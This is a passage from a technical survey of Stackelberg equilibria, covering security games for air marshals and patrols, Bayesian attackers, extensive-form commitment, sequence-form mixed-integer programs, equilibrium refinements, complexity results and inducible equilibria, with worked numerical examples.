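| Three or more targets | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the air marshals' problem, each tour pairs an outbound flight with a return flight, so every pair joins two separate groups. With identical marshals, the problem is tractable even for arbitrary pairs, although in that case coverage probabilities that add up correctly may not correspond to any mix of allocations. The algorithm therefore uses the original program, with one variable per allocation, and finds the few allocations it needs through a matching calculation.

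The proof for schedules of three targets uses a game with 3k targets and k identical guards, each of whom can cover any triple on a given list. The defender can cover every target all the time only if the list contains k disjoint triples. Deciding whether it does is a standard NP-hard problem, and a fast algorithm for computing V(G) would solve it, since the answer is yes exactly when V(G) equals 1. Because the game is zero-sum, the difficulty comes entirely from the allocations rather than from commitment.

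NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and practical instances can be easier. Kiekintveld and colleagues adapted ERASER to handle schedules and tested it on an air-marshal example with real flight data and invented payoffs. The adapted version took 1.57 seconds on a problem with about 85,000 allocations, on which DOBSS ran out of memory.

### Attackers of several types

A defender may also be unsure whom it faces. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the follower belongs to one of several types, each with its own payoffs, and the leader knows only the probability of each type. Every type observes the commitment and plays its best response. The value V(G) is the highest expected payoff across the types that the leader can get from a single commitment.

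Suppose that in the game with targets A and B, the attacker is ordinary with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 is a second type that gets only 1 from an uncovered B. The second type hits A unless the guard is there with probability at least 5/6. The defender can deter both types from A by choosing c = 5/6, which yields −0.83 whichever type appears. Or it can choose c = 5/8, deter only the ordinary attacker, and expect 0.9 × (−0.625) + 0.1 × (−1.875) = −0.75. Deterring only the ordinary attacker is better here, but deterring both would be better if the second type had a probability above 1/6.

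To find this answer with the multiple-program method, the defender writes one program for each combination of responses. Two targets and two types require four programs, because both types can hit A, both can hit B, or they can split in either of two ways. Ten targets and five types require 10⁵, or 100,000. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is NP-hard.

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, designed DOBSS for this problem. It replaces the many linear programs by a single program in which some variables can take only the values 0 and 1. For each type and each action j there is a variable q_j that equals 1 if the type plays j, and for each type there is a variable a that stands for its best payoff. The program contains the constraint

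0 ≤ a − (the type's expected payoff from j) ≤ (1 − q_j) M,

where M is a very large number. If q_j is 1, the right-hand side is 0 and j must yield exactly a. If q_j is 0, the right-hand side is so large that it imposes no limit. The types interact only through the leader's commitment, so ten actions and five types need 50 zero-one variables instead of 100,000 programs. Solving such a program can still take exponential time in the worst case. DOBSS also lists every allocation, which is why it fails on games with many resources. It suits a handful of known types better than attackers whose payoffs vary over a continuous range.

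### When the attacker may not be watching

All of these computations assume that the attacker observes the coverage. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues questioned this assumption for undercover officers and asked what a defender should do when it can't tell whether the attacker is watching. If the attacker isn't watching, the natural recommendation is a Nash strategy. They proved that if every subset of a schedule is itself a schedule, so that a resource can always cover fewer targets than it might, any SSE strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy, and the defender doesn't have to choose between the two.

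The proof uses the defender's minimax strategies, the commitments that make the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. Korzhyk and colleagues first show that these are exactly the defender's Nash strategies in every security game. The defender's gain from covering a target is the probability of an attack there times the difference that coverage makes to the defender's payoff. Rescaling the attack probabilities can therefore turn the game into a zero-sum game in which the defender has the same best responses, and in zero-sum games the Nash strategies are the minimax strategies.

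They then show that an SSE strategy must be minimax. Suppose that it gave the attacker a payoff above the minimum. The defender could instead start from a minimax strategy and remove a little coverage from the targets that were tied under the SSE strategy, until attacking any of them gave a payoff slightly above the minimum. The attacker would still choose among the same targets, but all of them would have more coverage than under the SSE strategy, so the defender would do better than in the SSE, which is impossible. Removing coverage from some targets and leaving the rest alone requires the condition on subsets.

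The game with targets A and B illustrates the result. In the Nash equilibrium, the guard covers A with probability 5/8, just as in the SSE, and the attacker hits A with probability 1/6 and B with probability 5/6. Guarding either target is then worth 5/6 (5 × 1/6 at A and 1 × 5/6 at B), so the guard has no reason to change. The defender gets −0.83, compared with −0.625 in the SSE. The defender can therefore use the same strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching, but can't count on getting the SSE value.

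The condition always holds when each schedule covers a single target, as with the patrols at Los Angeles airport. It fails for air marshals, who must fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle fly one leg as a civilian, but Korzhyk and colleagues doubt that an attacker would believe the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking.

Without the condition, the two recommendations can differ sharply. In one of their examples, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

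| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker never wants to attack targets 3 or 4, and the defender wants the attack to fall on target 1. In the SSE, the guard spends half its time at targets 3 and 4. This leaves target 1 just attractive enough to tie with target 2 at an attacker payoff of 3.5, and the defender earns 9.5. If the attacker can't observe the guard, time spent at targets 3 and 4 gains the defender nothing. The defender's only Nash strategy is then to keep the guard at targets 1 and 2 all the time, so the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender gets −2.

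To see how common such games are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many combinations of resources and schedules. They computed an SSE strategy for each game, then used a linear program to look for an attacker strategy that would form a Nash equilibrium with it. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, fewer than 6% of the games had no such attacker strategy, and none lacked one when there were many schedules. This is reassuring for air marshals, who have many possible tours, although real payoffs may not resemble random ones.

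The agreement breaks down much more often when the attacker can hit two or three targets at once, even with single-target schedules. Suppose the defender loses 10 from an attack on target 1 if it is covered and 11 if it isn't, and loses 0 or 3 from an attack on target 2 or 3. The attacker gains 1 from target 1 if it is covered and 3 if it isn't, gains 0 or 2 from each of the others, and hits two of the three. If the attacker can see the coverage, the defender protects target 1 with probability 2/3, which sends both attacks to the other targets, and expects a payoff of −5. If the coverage is hidden, it can't deter attacks. Covering target 1 would then reduce the loss there by only 1, so the defender leaves it uncovered and expects −12.5. Korzhyk and colleagues leave open what the defender should do in such cases when it is unclear whether the attacker can see the coverage. They suggest modelling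 that uncertainty with a game in which the attacker observes the commitment with some known probability.

### Systems in use

Security agencies have used these methods since 2007, when ARMOR went into service at Los Angeles airport. IRIS assigns US air marshals to flights, PROTECT plans Coast Guard patrols, and PAWS plans ranger patrols against poachers. Evidence of their effect is limited. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, warn that running times and proofs of optimality may be largely irrelevant to how well a system works once deployed. Lecture slides from Harvard (2022) cite cost-benefit studies that put the savings at $30 million for ARMOR and $35 million for PROTECT, but these figures don't show how many attacks the systems deterred. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource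 Allocation*, propose using security games to allocate scarce auditors and reviewers in the training, evaluation and deployment of AI models.

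## Strong Stackelberg equilibrium in extensive-form games

In a security game, the defender allocates its resources once and the attacker then picks a target. Many contests continue beyond these two moves, as when guards respond to suspicious behaviour or park rangers change their route after finding tracks. Bošanský and Čermák (2015), in *Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, point out that most applications of Stackelberg equilibrium leave out such reactions. A leader who can react must commit to a plan for every situation that could arise, including those the plan prevents.

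### Game trees and the sequence form

An extensive-form game represents a contest with several moves as a tree. Play starts at the root and follows one branch at each node until it reaches a leaf, where both players receive their payoffs. Every other node belongs to the leader, to the follower or to chance, which picks branches with fixed probabilities that both players know. Nodes that a player can't tell apart when it has to move form an information set, and the player must act the same way at all of them. In a card game, an information set contains one node for each hand the opponent might hold. A game has perfect information if every information set contains a single node. It has perfect recall if the players never forget what they did or learned earlier. The tree algorithms below assume perfect recall. The leader is the player who commits to a strategy first, even if the follower moves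 first in the tree.

A pure strategy in a tree names one action for each of the player's information sets. Suppose chance deals the follower one of ten cards, and the follower then chooses between two actions. The follower has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pure strategies, and with twenty cards it would have more than a million. The method that solves one linear program per follower action would need one for each of these pure strategies.

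The sequence form avoids this growth. A sequence is the list of a player's own actions on the path from the root to some node. With ten cards the follower has only 21 sequences, namely two for each card and the empty sequence ∅. A player's realization plan r gives each sequence σ a probability r(σ), which is the probability that the player takes all the actions in σ if the other moves allow it. A valid plan satisfies

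r(∅) = 1, and r(σ) = Σ_a r(σa) at every information set,

where σ is the sequence that leads to the information set and σa is the same sequence followed by action a. Perfect recall guarantees that only one sequence leads there. A leader who plays a with probability 0.5 and then b with probability 0.4 gives the sequence ab a probability of 0.2. Dividing r(σa) by r(σ) recovers the probability of a at that point.

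Let σ_L(z) and σ_F(z) be the sequences of the leader and the follower that lead to leaf z, and let C(z) be the product of the chance probabilities on the way. The leader's expected payoff is then

Σ_z r_L(σ_L(z)) r_F(σ_F(z)) C(z) u_L(z).

When the follower's plan is fixed, the expected payoffs are linear in the leader's plan, so linear programming still works. If the variables were instead the probabilities of single actions, a path on which the leader moved three times would contribute a product of three unknowns.

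### An entry game

Suppose one firm, the leader, controls a market and another firm, the follower, is thinking of entering it. If the follower stays out, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the follower enters, the leader can start a price war, which gives both firms −1, or accommodate the follower, which gives the leader 1 and the follower 2.

Without commitment, we can solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last move. After entry, the leader accommodates to get 1 instead of the −1 from fighting. The follower foresees this and enters to get 2 instead of the 1 from staying out, so the leader gets 1. In another Nash equilibrium, the leader plans to fight and the follower stays out, but the leader would not carry out that plan if the follower entered.

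If the leader commits to fighting with probability q, the follower expects −q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 3q from entering, so it stays out if q is at least 1/3.

| Probability of fighting | Follower expects from entering | Follower's best response | Leader expects | Leader expects after entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | enter | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | enter | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | 1 | tie | 2 if out, 1/3 if in | 1/3 |
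| 0.34 | 0.98 | stay out | 2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | −1 | stay out | 2 | −1 |

The SSE value is 2, and the leader earns it with any q from 1/3 to 1. Any q above 1/3 makes staying out the follower's unique best response, so the value doesn't depend on how the tie at q = 1/3 is broken. The leader relies on a threat it would not want to carry out, because fighting gives it 2 less than accommodating. It never takes this loss, because the threat keeps the follower out. Harvard's *Extensive-Form Games* (2026), a set of lecture notes, has a similar example in which the Soviet Union raises its equilibrium payoff from 1 to 2 by removing its own option to compromise if the United States responds.

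V(G) also includes what the leader gains from promises. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček, 2021) describes a tree in which the follower can end the game, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 1, or let the leader choose between (2, 0) and (0, 2), with the leader's payoff first. Without commitment, the leader would choose (2, 0), so the follower ends the game. If the leader commits to mixing the two evenly, the follower's expected payoff from letting it choose is 1, so the follower does, and the leader gets 1 instead of 0. To keep this promise, the leader must choose (0, 2) half the time, against its own interest, whereas it never has to carry out a threat that works.

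Whether V(G) is a realistic benchmark in a tree therefore depends on whether the leader can bind itself to such responses. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) note in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* that opening a shop is evidently a commitment because it costs money, but that a leader who commits to responses to future events needs a way to enforce its threats. Such a commitment is also harder to observe. An attacker can learn how often patrols visit a terminal by watching them, but if the threat to fight keeps every potential entrant out, none of them sees how the leader responds, so the leader must make q known by other means.

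### Mistakes and refinements

All values of q from 1/3 to 1 earn the leader 2, but they differ if the follower enters by mistake. The leader then expects −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q, which falls from 1/3 at q = 1/3 to −1 at q = 1. Bulinski and colleagues proved that the optimal commitment is almost always unique in a payoff matrix drawn at random. Their result doesn't carry over to this tree, because the payoffs from staying out are the same whatever the leader planned to do after entry. Changing the payoffs slightly moves the threshold of 1/3 but leaves a range of optimal commitments.

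Farina, Marchesi and colleagues (2018), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment*, choose among such commitments with a method that Reinhard Selten used for Nash equilibria in 1975. Give every action a small minimum probability, so that play sometimes reaches every part of the tree, and find the best commitment in this perturbed game. Then let the minimum shrink to zero and see where the commitment ends up. If the follower enters by mistake with probability ε, a leader with q of at least 1/3 expects

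2(1 − ε) + ε(1 − 2q) = 2 − ε(1 + 2q).

This is highest at q = 1/3 for every positive ε, so the method selects the mildest threat. But the follower is indifferent at q = 1/3, and deliberate entry would reduce the leader's payoff by 5/3. To address both problems, the leader can choose q = 0.34, which makes the follower strictly prefer to stay out and lowers the leader's payoff after a mistake only from 0.33 to 0.32.

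Protection against mistakes differs from protection against wrong estimates of the follower's payoffs. In an example from Farina and colleagues, the leader can end the game with 5 for each player or pass the move to the follower. The follower can then end the game with 10 for the leader and 1 for itself, or pass the move back, in which case the follower gets 0 and the leader chooses between 0 and 1 for itself. The SSE value is 10 whatever the leader plans for its last move, and the refinement also requires the leader to plan to take 1. Under a commitment that is robust to errors in the follower's estimated payoffs, the leader might instead take the 5 at the start, in case passing back is worth more to the follower than the leader thinks.

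The method has a serious problem when the SSE relies on a tie. Suppose the follower can take 1 for each player or let the leader choose between (10, 1) and (0, 0), with the leader's payoff listed first. If the leader commits to (10, 1), the follower is indifferent and lets the leader choose, so V(G) is 10. But if the leader must choose (0, 0) with probability ε > 0, the follower expects at most 1 − ε from letting the leader choose. The follower therefore takes the 1, and the leader gets 1 however small ε is. Farina and colleagues conclude that the limit of the SSEs of perturbed games may not be an SSE of the original game. No commitment gives the follower more than 1, so the response that gives the leader 10 isn't inducible, and the pessimistic value is also 1.

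They solve this by dropping the favourable tie rule. They call a pair of strategies a Stackelberg equilibrium if it is optimal for the leader under at least one tie-breaking rule, and prove that limits of such equilibria are always Stackelberg equilibria in the same sense. This requirement is weak, because it excludes a commitment only if some other commitment would earn the leader more no matter how the follower broke ties.

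In *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium*, Marchesi, Farina and colleagues (2018) define a refinement by the conditions each player's strategy must meet. The follower plays a best response at each of its information sets, allowing for later mistakes by the leader but not by itself. The leader's plan must be optimal at each of its information sets, including those reached only after an error, allowing only for later mistakes by the follower. Such equilibria can be found by giving each sequence of actions a minimum probability and letting the minimums go to zero, but the minimum for a longer sequence must shrink faster than the minimum for the shorter sequence it extends. Suppose a leader must make a bad first move with probability at least ε, and must play each of the two sequences that extend it with probability at least ε/3. After the bad move, the leader plays the worse of the two next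 actions a third of the time, however small ε is, so the limit strategy is not optimal there.

### Which trees are easy to solve

For payoff matrices, V(G) is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. In game trees, finding a Nash equilibrium remains PPAD-complete, while computing V(G) is NP-hard in most cases. Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer established this in 2010, and Letchford's *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (2013) lists four cases with polynomial-time algorithms and six that are NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm exists for two-player games with mixed commitments if the tree has perfect information and no chance moves.

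That algorithm works from the leaves up, computing the pairs of payoffs that the leader can bring about from each node. At a leader node, these are the pairs available at the next nodes and the mixtures between them. At a follower node, the leader can steer play to a branch only if the follower's payoff there is at least the lowest payoff the leader can hold it to on each other branch. In the entry game, the pairs available after entry form the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 2). The leader can hold an entrant to −1, which is less than the follower's payoff of 1 from staying out, so (2, 1) is available at the root. Pairs with entry are available only if the follower gets at least 1, and the best of these gives the leader 1, so the leader's highest payoff is 2. A second pass down the tree finds the commitment that produces it. According to Bošanský and colleagues, the running time is at most proportional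 to the number of decision points times the square of the number of leaves.

A single chance move is enough to make computing a strong Stackelberg equilibrium NP-hard, as a reduction from the knapsack problem shows. The follower can leave at the start, in which case it loses W/n and the leader gets 0. If it stays, chance picks one of n items with equal probability. If the follower accepts item i, it loses w_i and the leader gains v_i. If it refuses, the leader gains nothing and decides whether the follower loses w_i or nothing. A leader who commits to imposing the loss makes the follower indifferent, so the follower accepts. Under any weaker threat, it refuses. The follower stays only if the weights w_i of the items it would accept add up to at most W, so the leader must find the most valuable set of items within that limit, which is the knapsack problem.

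The hardness is comparatively mild for trees with perfect information and chance moves. Bošanský and colleagues give a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for these trees, which comes as close to V(G) as the user wants in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the precision required. They also show that the problem is NP-hard without chance if the players move simultaneously at some points, and they leave open whether a similar scheme exists for those games.

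Hidden information also makes the problem NP-hard, even without chance moves. Farina and colleagues prove this with a game built from a logical formula, in which the leader's commitment assigns true or false to each variable. The follower can accept the assignment or challenge one of the formula's clauses, and gains by challenging a clause that the assignment makes false. The leader gets 1 if some assignment makes the whole formula true, and less than 1 otherwise. This construction works however the follower breaks ties, while Letchford and Conitzer's earlier one covered only ties broken in the leader's favour.

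When several paths lead to the same state, a computer can store the game more compactly as a graph in which branches merge. Computing V(G) on such a graph is NP-hard even with perfect information and no chance moves, because the leader must act the same way in a state regardless of the path taken to it. Aradhye and colleagues remove this restriction by letting the leader remember something about the path. The leader commits to a strategy with a public memory state that specifies a recommended action for the follower. If the follower deviates, the memory switches permanently to a "red flag" state, in which the leader keeps the follower's payoff as low as possible. The memory size is proportional to the size of the graph, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the leader never does worse than without memory. The problem becomes NP-hard again if the game has chance moves.

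A fixed number of rounds can also make computation easier. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) studies a principal who commits to a policy for responding to reports from an agent who alone sees the true state. For example, a company might set a research group's budget based on the group's own annual reports. This kind of problem is a Stackelberg game with hidden information, and it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of rounds is fixed. For long horizons, it is NP-hard to guarantee even slightly more than 7/8 of the principal's best payoff. If the agent cares only about the current round, the time needed grows only linearly with the number of rounds.

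### A program for trees with hidden information

Bošanský and Čermák wrote the first algorithm made specifically for computing an SSE in two-player trees with hidden information. It is a mixed-integer program like DOBSS, but it uses sequences in place of complete strategies. Its objective is

maximise Σ_z p(z) C(z) u_L(z),

where p(z) is the probability that the two players' own choices lead to leaf z. The leader's realization plan r_L and the follower's plan r_F both have to satisfy the conditions for a valid plan. Each r_F(σ) must be 0 or 1, because the follower always has a pure best response.

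The next constraints calculate what each follower action is worth. For every follower information set I, reached by sequence σ, and every action a available there,

v(I) = s(σa) + Σ_I′ v(I′) + Σ_τ r_L(τ) g_F(τ, σa).

The last sum covers the leaves that the follower reaches with a as its final action. For each leader sequence τ, g_F(τ, σa) is the sum of C(z)u_F(z) over the leaves where the two players' sequences are τ and σa. The sum over I′ covers the follower's next information sets after a. The two sums add up to the value of a. The slack s(σa) is the difference between v(I) and this value. It is never negative, so v(I) is at least as large as the value of every action.

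To make the follower play a best response, the program limits the slack with a large number M, as DOBSS does:

0 ≤ s(σa) ≤ (1 − r_F(σa)) M.

The slack is therefore zero for every action that the follower plays.

The remaining constraints determine p(z) without multiplying the two plans:

0 ≤ p(z) ≤ r_L(σ_L(z)), 0 ≤ p(z) ≤ r_F(σ_F(z)), and Σ_z C(z) p(z) = 1.

Since r_F is 0 or 1, the smaller of the two upper limits on p(z) equals the product of the plans. Without the condition on the sum, the program could still set p(z) to 0 at leaves where the leader's payoff is negative. Bošanský and Čermák print that condition without C(z), which is correct only if the tree has no chance moves.

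In the entry game, let r_L(fight) = q. The constraints for the follower's two actions are v = s(out) + 1 and v = s(enter) + 2 − 3q. If the follower stays out, s(out) = 0, so v = 1 and s(enter) = 3q − 1. Because s(enter) can't be negative, q must be at least 1/3, and the leader gets 2. If the follower enters, s(enter) = 0 and q can be at most 1/3, so the leader gets 1 − 2q, which is at most 1. The optimal value is therefore 2. Every q from 1/3 to 1 achieves it, so the program may well return q = 1, which commits the leader to fighting for certain.

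The program's size grows linearly with the size of the game tree, and it has one zero-one variable for each follower sequence. Bošanský and Čermák tested it on a search game in which the leader's two patrols try to catch a follower who is crossing a graph and may erase its tracks. With five steps, the program took about 11 minutes, while the older method, which solves one linear program per follower strategy, took more than 2 hours. With six steps, the tree had about 860,000 nodes, and only the program finished, in 6.3 hours. On random trees where the follower had about 4,000 pure plans, the program took 225 milliseconds and the older method took more than 80 minutes. The program took up to two days on the largest random trees, where the follower had more than ten million plans.

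Games were harder to solve when the players' interests conflicted more. For games with 4,000 plans, the program took 193 milliseconds when the payoffs had a correlation of −0.2 and 410 milliseconds when the correlation was −0.8.

### Commitment with signals

A natural way to save time is to fix some of the follower's choices, calculate an upper limit on what the leader could still earn, and discard the case if the limit is too low. Bošanský and Čermák had no good upper limit. The most the leader could earn by also choosing the follower's remaining actions was too high a limit to save any time. Giving the leader the extra power to send the follower private signals, and to make its own behaviour depend on them, yields a better limit.

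Bošanský and colleagues define a Stackelberg extensive-form correlated equilibrium. Before the game, the leader draws a recommendation for each of the follower's information sets, and reveals it only when the follower reaches that set. The follower knows the distribution of the recommendations, and the leader must choose the distribution so that the follower never gains by disobeying.

In a payoff matrix, signals don't help the leader, because von Stengel and Zamir's bound for correlated equilibria requires only that the follower obeys. In a game tree, the follower may have to decide before it knows which recommendation it will get later, so its choice only has to be attractive on average over the possible recommendations.

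The following tree, modelled on an example by Bošanský and colleagues, shows the effect. The follower can leave at once, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 2. If it stays, it goes to room A or room B, where the leader chooses the outcome.

| Room | Leader's options (leader's payoff first) |
|---|---|
| **A** | (4, 0) or (0, 2) |
| **B** | (0, 1) or (1, 3) |

Without signals, the leader must offer the follower at least 2 in one of the rooms. In A this requires choosing (0, 2) for certain, which gives the leader a payoff of 0. In B the leader can choose (1, 3), so V(G) is 1.

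With signals, the leader tosses a coin and tells the follower the result only after the follower has decided to stay. On heads, the leader recommends A and mixes its two options there evenly, for an average of (2, 1). If the follower chose B instead, the leader would choose (0, 1), so the follower gets 1 either way and obeys. On tails, the leader recommends B and chooses (1, 3) there. If the follower chose A instead, the leader would choose (4, 0). Before the toss, the follower expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2 from staying, the same as from leaving, and the leader expects (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If the follower learned the result before deciding whether to stay, it would leave on heads.

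V(G) is the correct benchmark for a leader who can't send such signals, and the value with signals can be far above it. If the leader got 0.1 instead of 1 from the outcome that gives the follower 3, V(G) would fall to 0.1, but the value with signals would still be 1.05. The value with signals is always an upper bound on V(G), because the leader can play its SSE strategy and recommend the follower's SSE response every time.

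The bound is much easier to compute. Čermák, Bošanský and colleagues (2016), in *Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, find it with one linear program for trees without chance moves. The variables are joint probabilities for pairs of sequences, one for the leader and one for the follower, and the constraints make the follower willing to obey. The leader needs no such constraints because it has already committed.

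| Type of tree | V(G) | Value with signals |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, no chance | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Perfect information, with chance | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Simultaneous moves, otherwise no hidden information | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Other hidden information, no chance | NP-hard | Polynomial |

Čermák and colleagues compute V(G) from the bound by checking the recommendations. If the solution recommends only one action at each of the follower's information sets, the signals carry no information, and the solution is an SSE. Otherwise, the algorithm takes the information set closest to the root with more than one recommended action and, for each action there, solves a new program that requires the leader to always recommend that action. It continues with the case that has the highest bound and stops when no remaining case can beat the best SSE candidate. In the two-room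 example, the first program returns 1.5 and recommends both rooms. Requiring A lowers the value to 0 and requiring B lowers it to 1, so V(G) is 1.

Two other versions of the algorithm use zero-one variables to enforce a single recommendation, one at the conflicting information set closest to the root and the other at all conflicting sets at once. Čermák and colleagues compared all three with the 2015 program on 844 random games, each with roughly 300,000 to 3 million follower plans.

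| Algorithm | Games solved within a second | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Program from 2015 | 2 | 2.5 hours |
| One linear program per action | 583 | 773 seconds |
| Zero-one variables, one information set at a time | 483 | 146 seconds |
| Zero-one variables, all conflicting sets | 529 | 57 seconds |

Solving one linear program per action is fastest when signals barely help the leader and few recommendations conflict, but it can be slow when many conflict. The new algorithms improved less on the 2015 program in the search game, where they took about a quarter of its time with six steps. The leader has very many sequences in that game and the follower has few. This suits the 2015 program, which grows linearly with the size of the tree, while the program with signals grows quadratically.

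If the tree has chance moves, a modified linear program still gives an upper bound, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. Marchesi and colleagues adapted the same method to quasi-perfect equilibria by adding minimum probabilities. Because these probabilities become extremely small, ordinary computer arithmetic is too imprecise, so they had to modify the solver to use exact fractions. Their algorithm handles games with thousands of nodes, but with a positive minimum probability it finds only an approximate refinement.

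### Trees too large to solve exactly

When a tree is too large to solve, the leader can compute a rough commitment for the entire game and then improve it in the part that play reaches. Programs that play poker use this kind of search. For a Stackelberg leader, a naive version would undo the commitment. If the leader in the entry game recalculated its best plan after entry, it would always accommodate, and a follower who knew this would enter. Safe search therefore limits the follower's payoff in the part of the tree being recalculated, so that the follower gets no more than the original commitment allowed if the leader made a threat, and no less if it made a promise.

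Function approximation lets the bottom-up algorithm for perfect-information trees handle larger games. At each node, a neural network estimates the leader's best payoff for each payoff the follower might receive. This replaces the exact calculation of which payoff pairs the leader can bring about. The estimates need to be accurate near the follower's thresholds. In the entry game, an error that sets q to 0.32 instead of 0.34 lowers the leader's payoff from 2 to 0.36.

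*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) relates the SSE to reinforcement learning, where it is a bilevel optimisation problem in which the leader optimises over the results of the follower's optimisation. The value of commitment corresponds to the gain from separating the two players' time scales, so that one learner adapts slowly enough for the other to respond. That the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour remains a separate assumption.

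## When the favourable tie-break cannot be relied on

Many researchers argue that the leader does not need the follower to break ties in its favour, because a tiny change in the commitment makes the desired response strictly better than the others. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) states that the leader "can always cause the follower to strictly prefer" one of the follower's best responses in this way, with only an infinitesimal loss. This holds only for inducible responses, which excludes action e in the extended two-by-two game. Restrictions on patrols can also make a response impossible to induce in a security game.

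### A guard with fixed routes

Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *Inducible Equilibrium for Security Games*, describe a game with one guard and four targets.

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

If the guard can go to any target, the SSE covers target 2 with probability 1/5 and each of the others with probability 4/15. The attacker's expected payoff is then 0.4 at every target, and the defender prefers an attack on target 2, where the defender's expected payoff is −0.4. The usual argument for the favourable tie-break works here, because moving a little coverage from target 2 to the other three makes target 2 the attacker's only best response.

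Now suppose the guard must follow one of four routes. Route A covers targets 1 and 2, route B covers target 3, route C covers target 4, and route D covers targets 2, 3 and 4. In the SSE, the guard takes A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, which covers every target with probability 1/3. The attacker's expected payoff is 0 at each target, and V(G) is −1/3, the defender's expected payoff from an attack on target 2.

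The defender can't make target 2 strictly better for the attacker than every other target. To lower coverage of target 2, the defender must use route A less, but this also lowers coverage of target 1, where each lost unit of coverage is worth 6 to the attacker, compared with 3 at target 2. Using route A more leaves less time for targets 3 and 4. Let p_A and p_D be the probabilities of routes A and D. Target 2 is at least as attractive as target 1 only if p_A ≥ 1/3 + p_D, and at least as attractive as both target 3 and target 4 only if p_A ≤ 1/3. Together these conditions require p_A = 1/3 and p_D = 0. Only the SSE commitment satisfies them, so the best-response region of target 2 is a single point.

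| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Attack set | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | all four | −1/3 if 2, −2/3 if 1, −4/3 if 3 or 4 |
| 0.32, 0.34, 0.34, 0 | 1 | −0.68 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 3 and 4 | −1.34 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1, 3 and 4 | −0.5 if 1, −1 if 3 or 4 |
| 0.49, 0, 0, 0.51 | 1 | −0.51 |

Near the SSE commitment, the defender can secure at most about −2/3, by using route A slightly less and accepting an attack on target 1. It can do better with a quite different commitment, randomizing between routes A and D with D slightly more likely. The attacker then strictly prefers target 1, and the defender gets close to −1/2, the upper limit on what any commitment can secure.

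### What a commitment guarantees

Guo and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition. Take every commitment x′ near x, and for each one calculate what the leader earns if the follower breaks ties against it. The utility guarantee of x is the highest payoff that the leader can approach in this way as x′ gets arbitrarily close to x. In symbols,

U^I(x) = limsup over x′ → x of min { u_L(x′, j) : j in BR(x′) }.

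An SSE strategy is overoptimistic if its utility guarantee is lower than V(G), and suboptimal if some other commitment has a higher guarantee. The SSE strategy in the route game is both, because its guarantee of −2/3 is lower than V(G) and lower than the −1/2 guaranteed by the even mixture of A and D.

A target is inducible if some commitment makes it the attacker's unique best response. A very small shift in the commitment x can't add a target to the attack set, because targets outside it are worse for the attacker by a fixed amount. The shift can only remove targets, and it can leave a single target only if that target is inducible. The utility guarantee of x is therefore the defender's highest payoff among the inducible targets in the attack set.

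Two targets are identical if they give the attacker the same expected payoff under every commitment, for example because the same routes cover both and their payoff values for the attacker match. Neither can be the attacker's unique best response, but the defender may be able to make both strictly better for the attacker than every other target. Guo and colleagues treat a group of identical targets as one target and assume that the attacker picks the member that is worst for the defender.

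An inducible Stackelberg equilibrium (ISE) is a commitment with the highest utility guarantee, together with the inducible target that provides it. Its value equals the pessimistic value of the game, which is −1/2 in the route game. Unlike a WSE, an ISE always exists, because the leader only needs to be able to get arbitrarily close to that value with nearby commitments.

The SSE and the ISE often coincide. Guo and colleagues prove that if every subset of a schedule is itself a schedule, every SSE in which the attacked target has some coverage is also an ISE. The guard can then occasionally skip the desired target and do everything else as before, which makes that target strictly more attractive and leaves the others unchanged. Korzhyk and colleagues needed the same condition to show that an SSE strategy is also a Nash strategy. The condition fails for air marshals, and for a patrol that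 protects everything within a certain radius and can't exclude a single building.

Without the condition, the SSE strategy can be far worse than the ISE strategy. In one family of games with a single guard, the SSE strategy spreads the guard evenly over n − 1 schedules to bring a particular target into the attack set. That target isn't inducible, and the strategy guarantees only 1/(n − 1). Two schedules, one of which the SSE strategy never uses, cover all the targets between them, and choosing each with equal probability guarantees 1/2 for every n.

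### How often the promised value is out of reach

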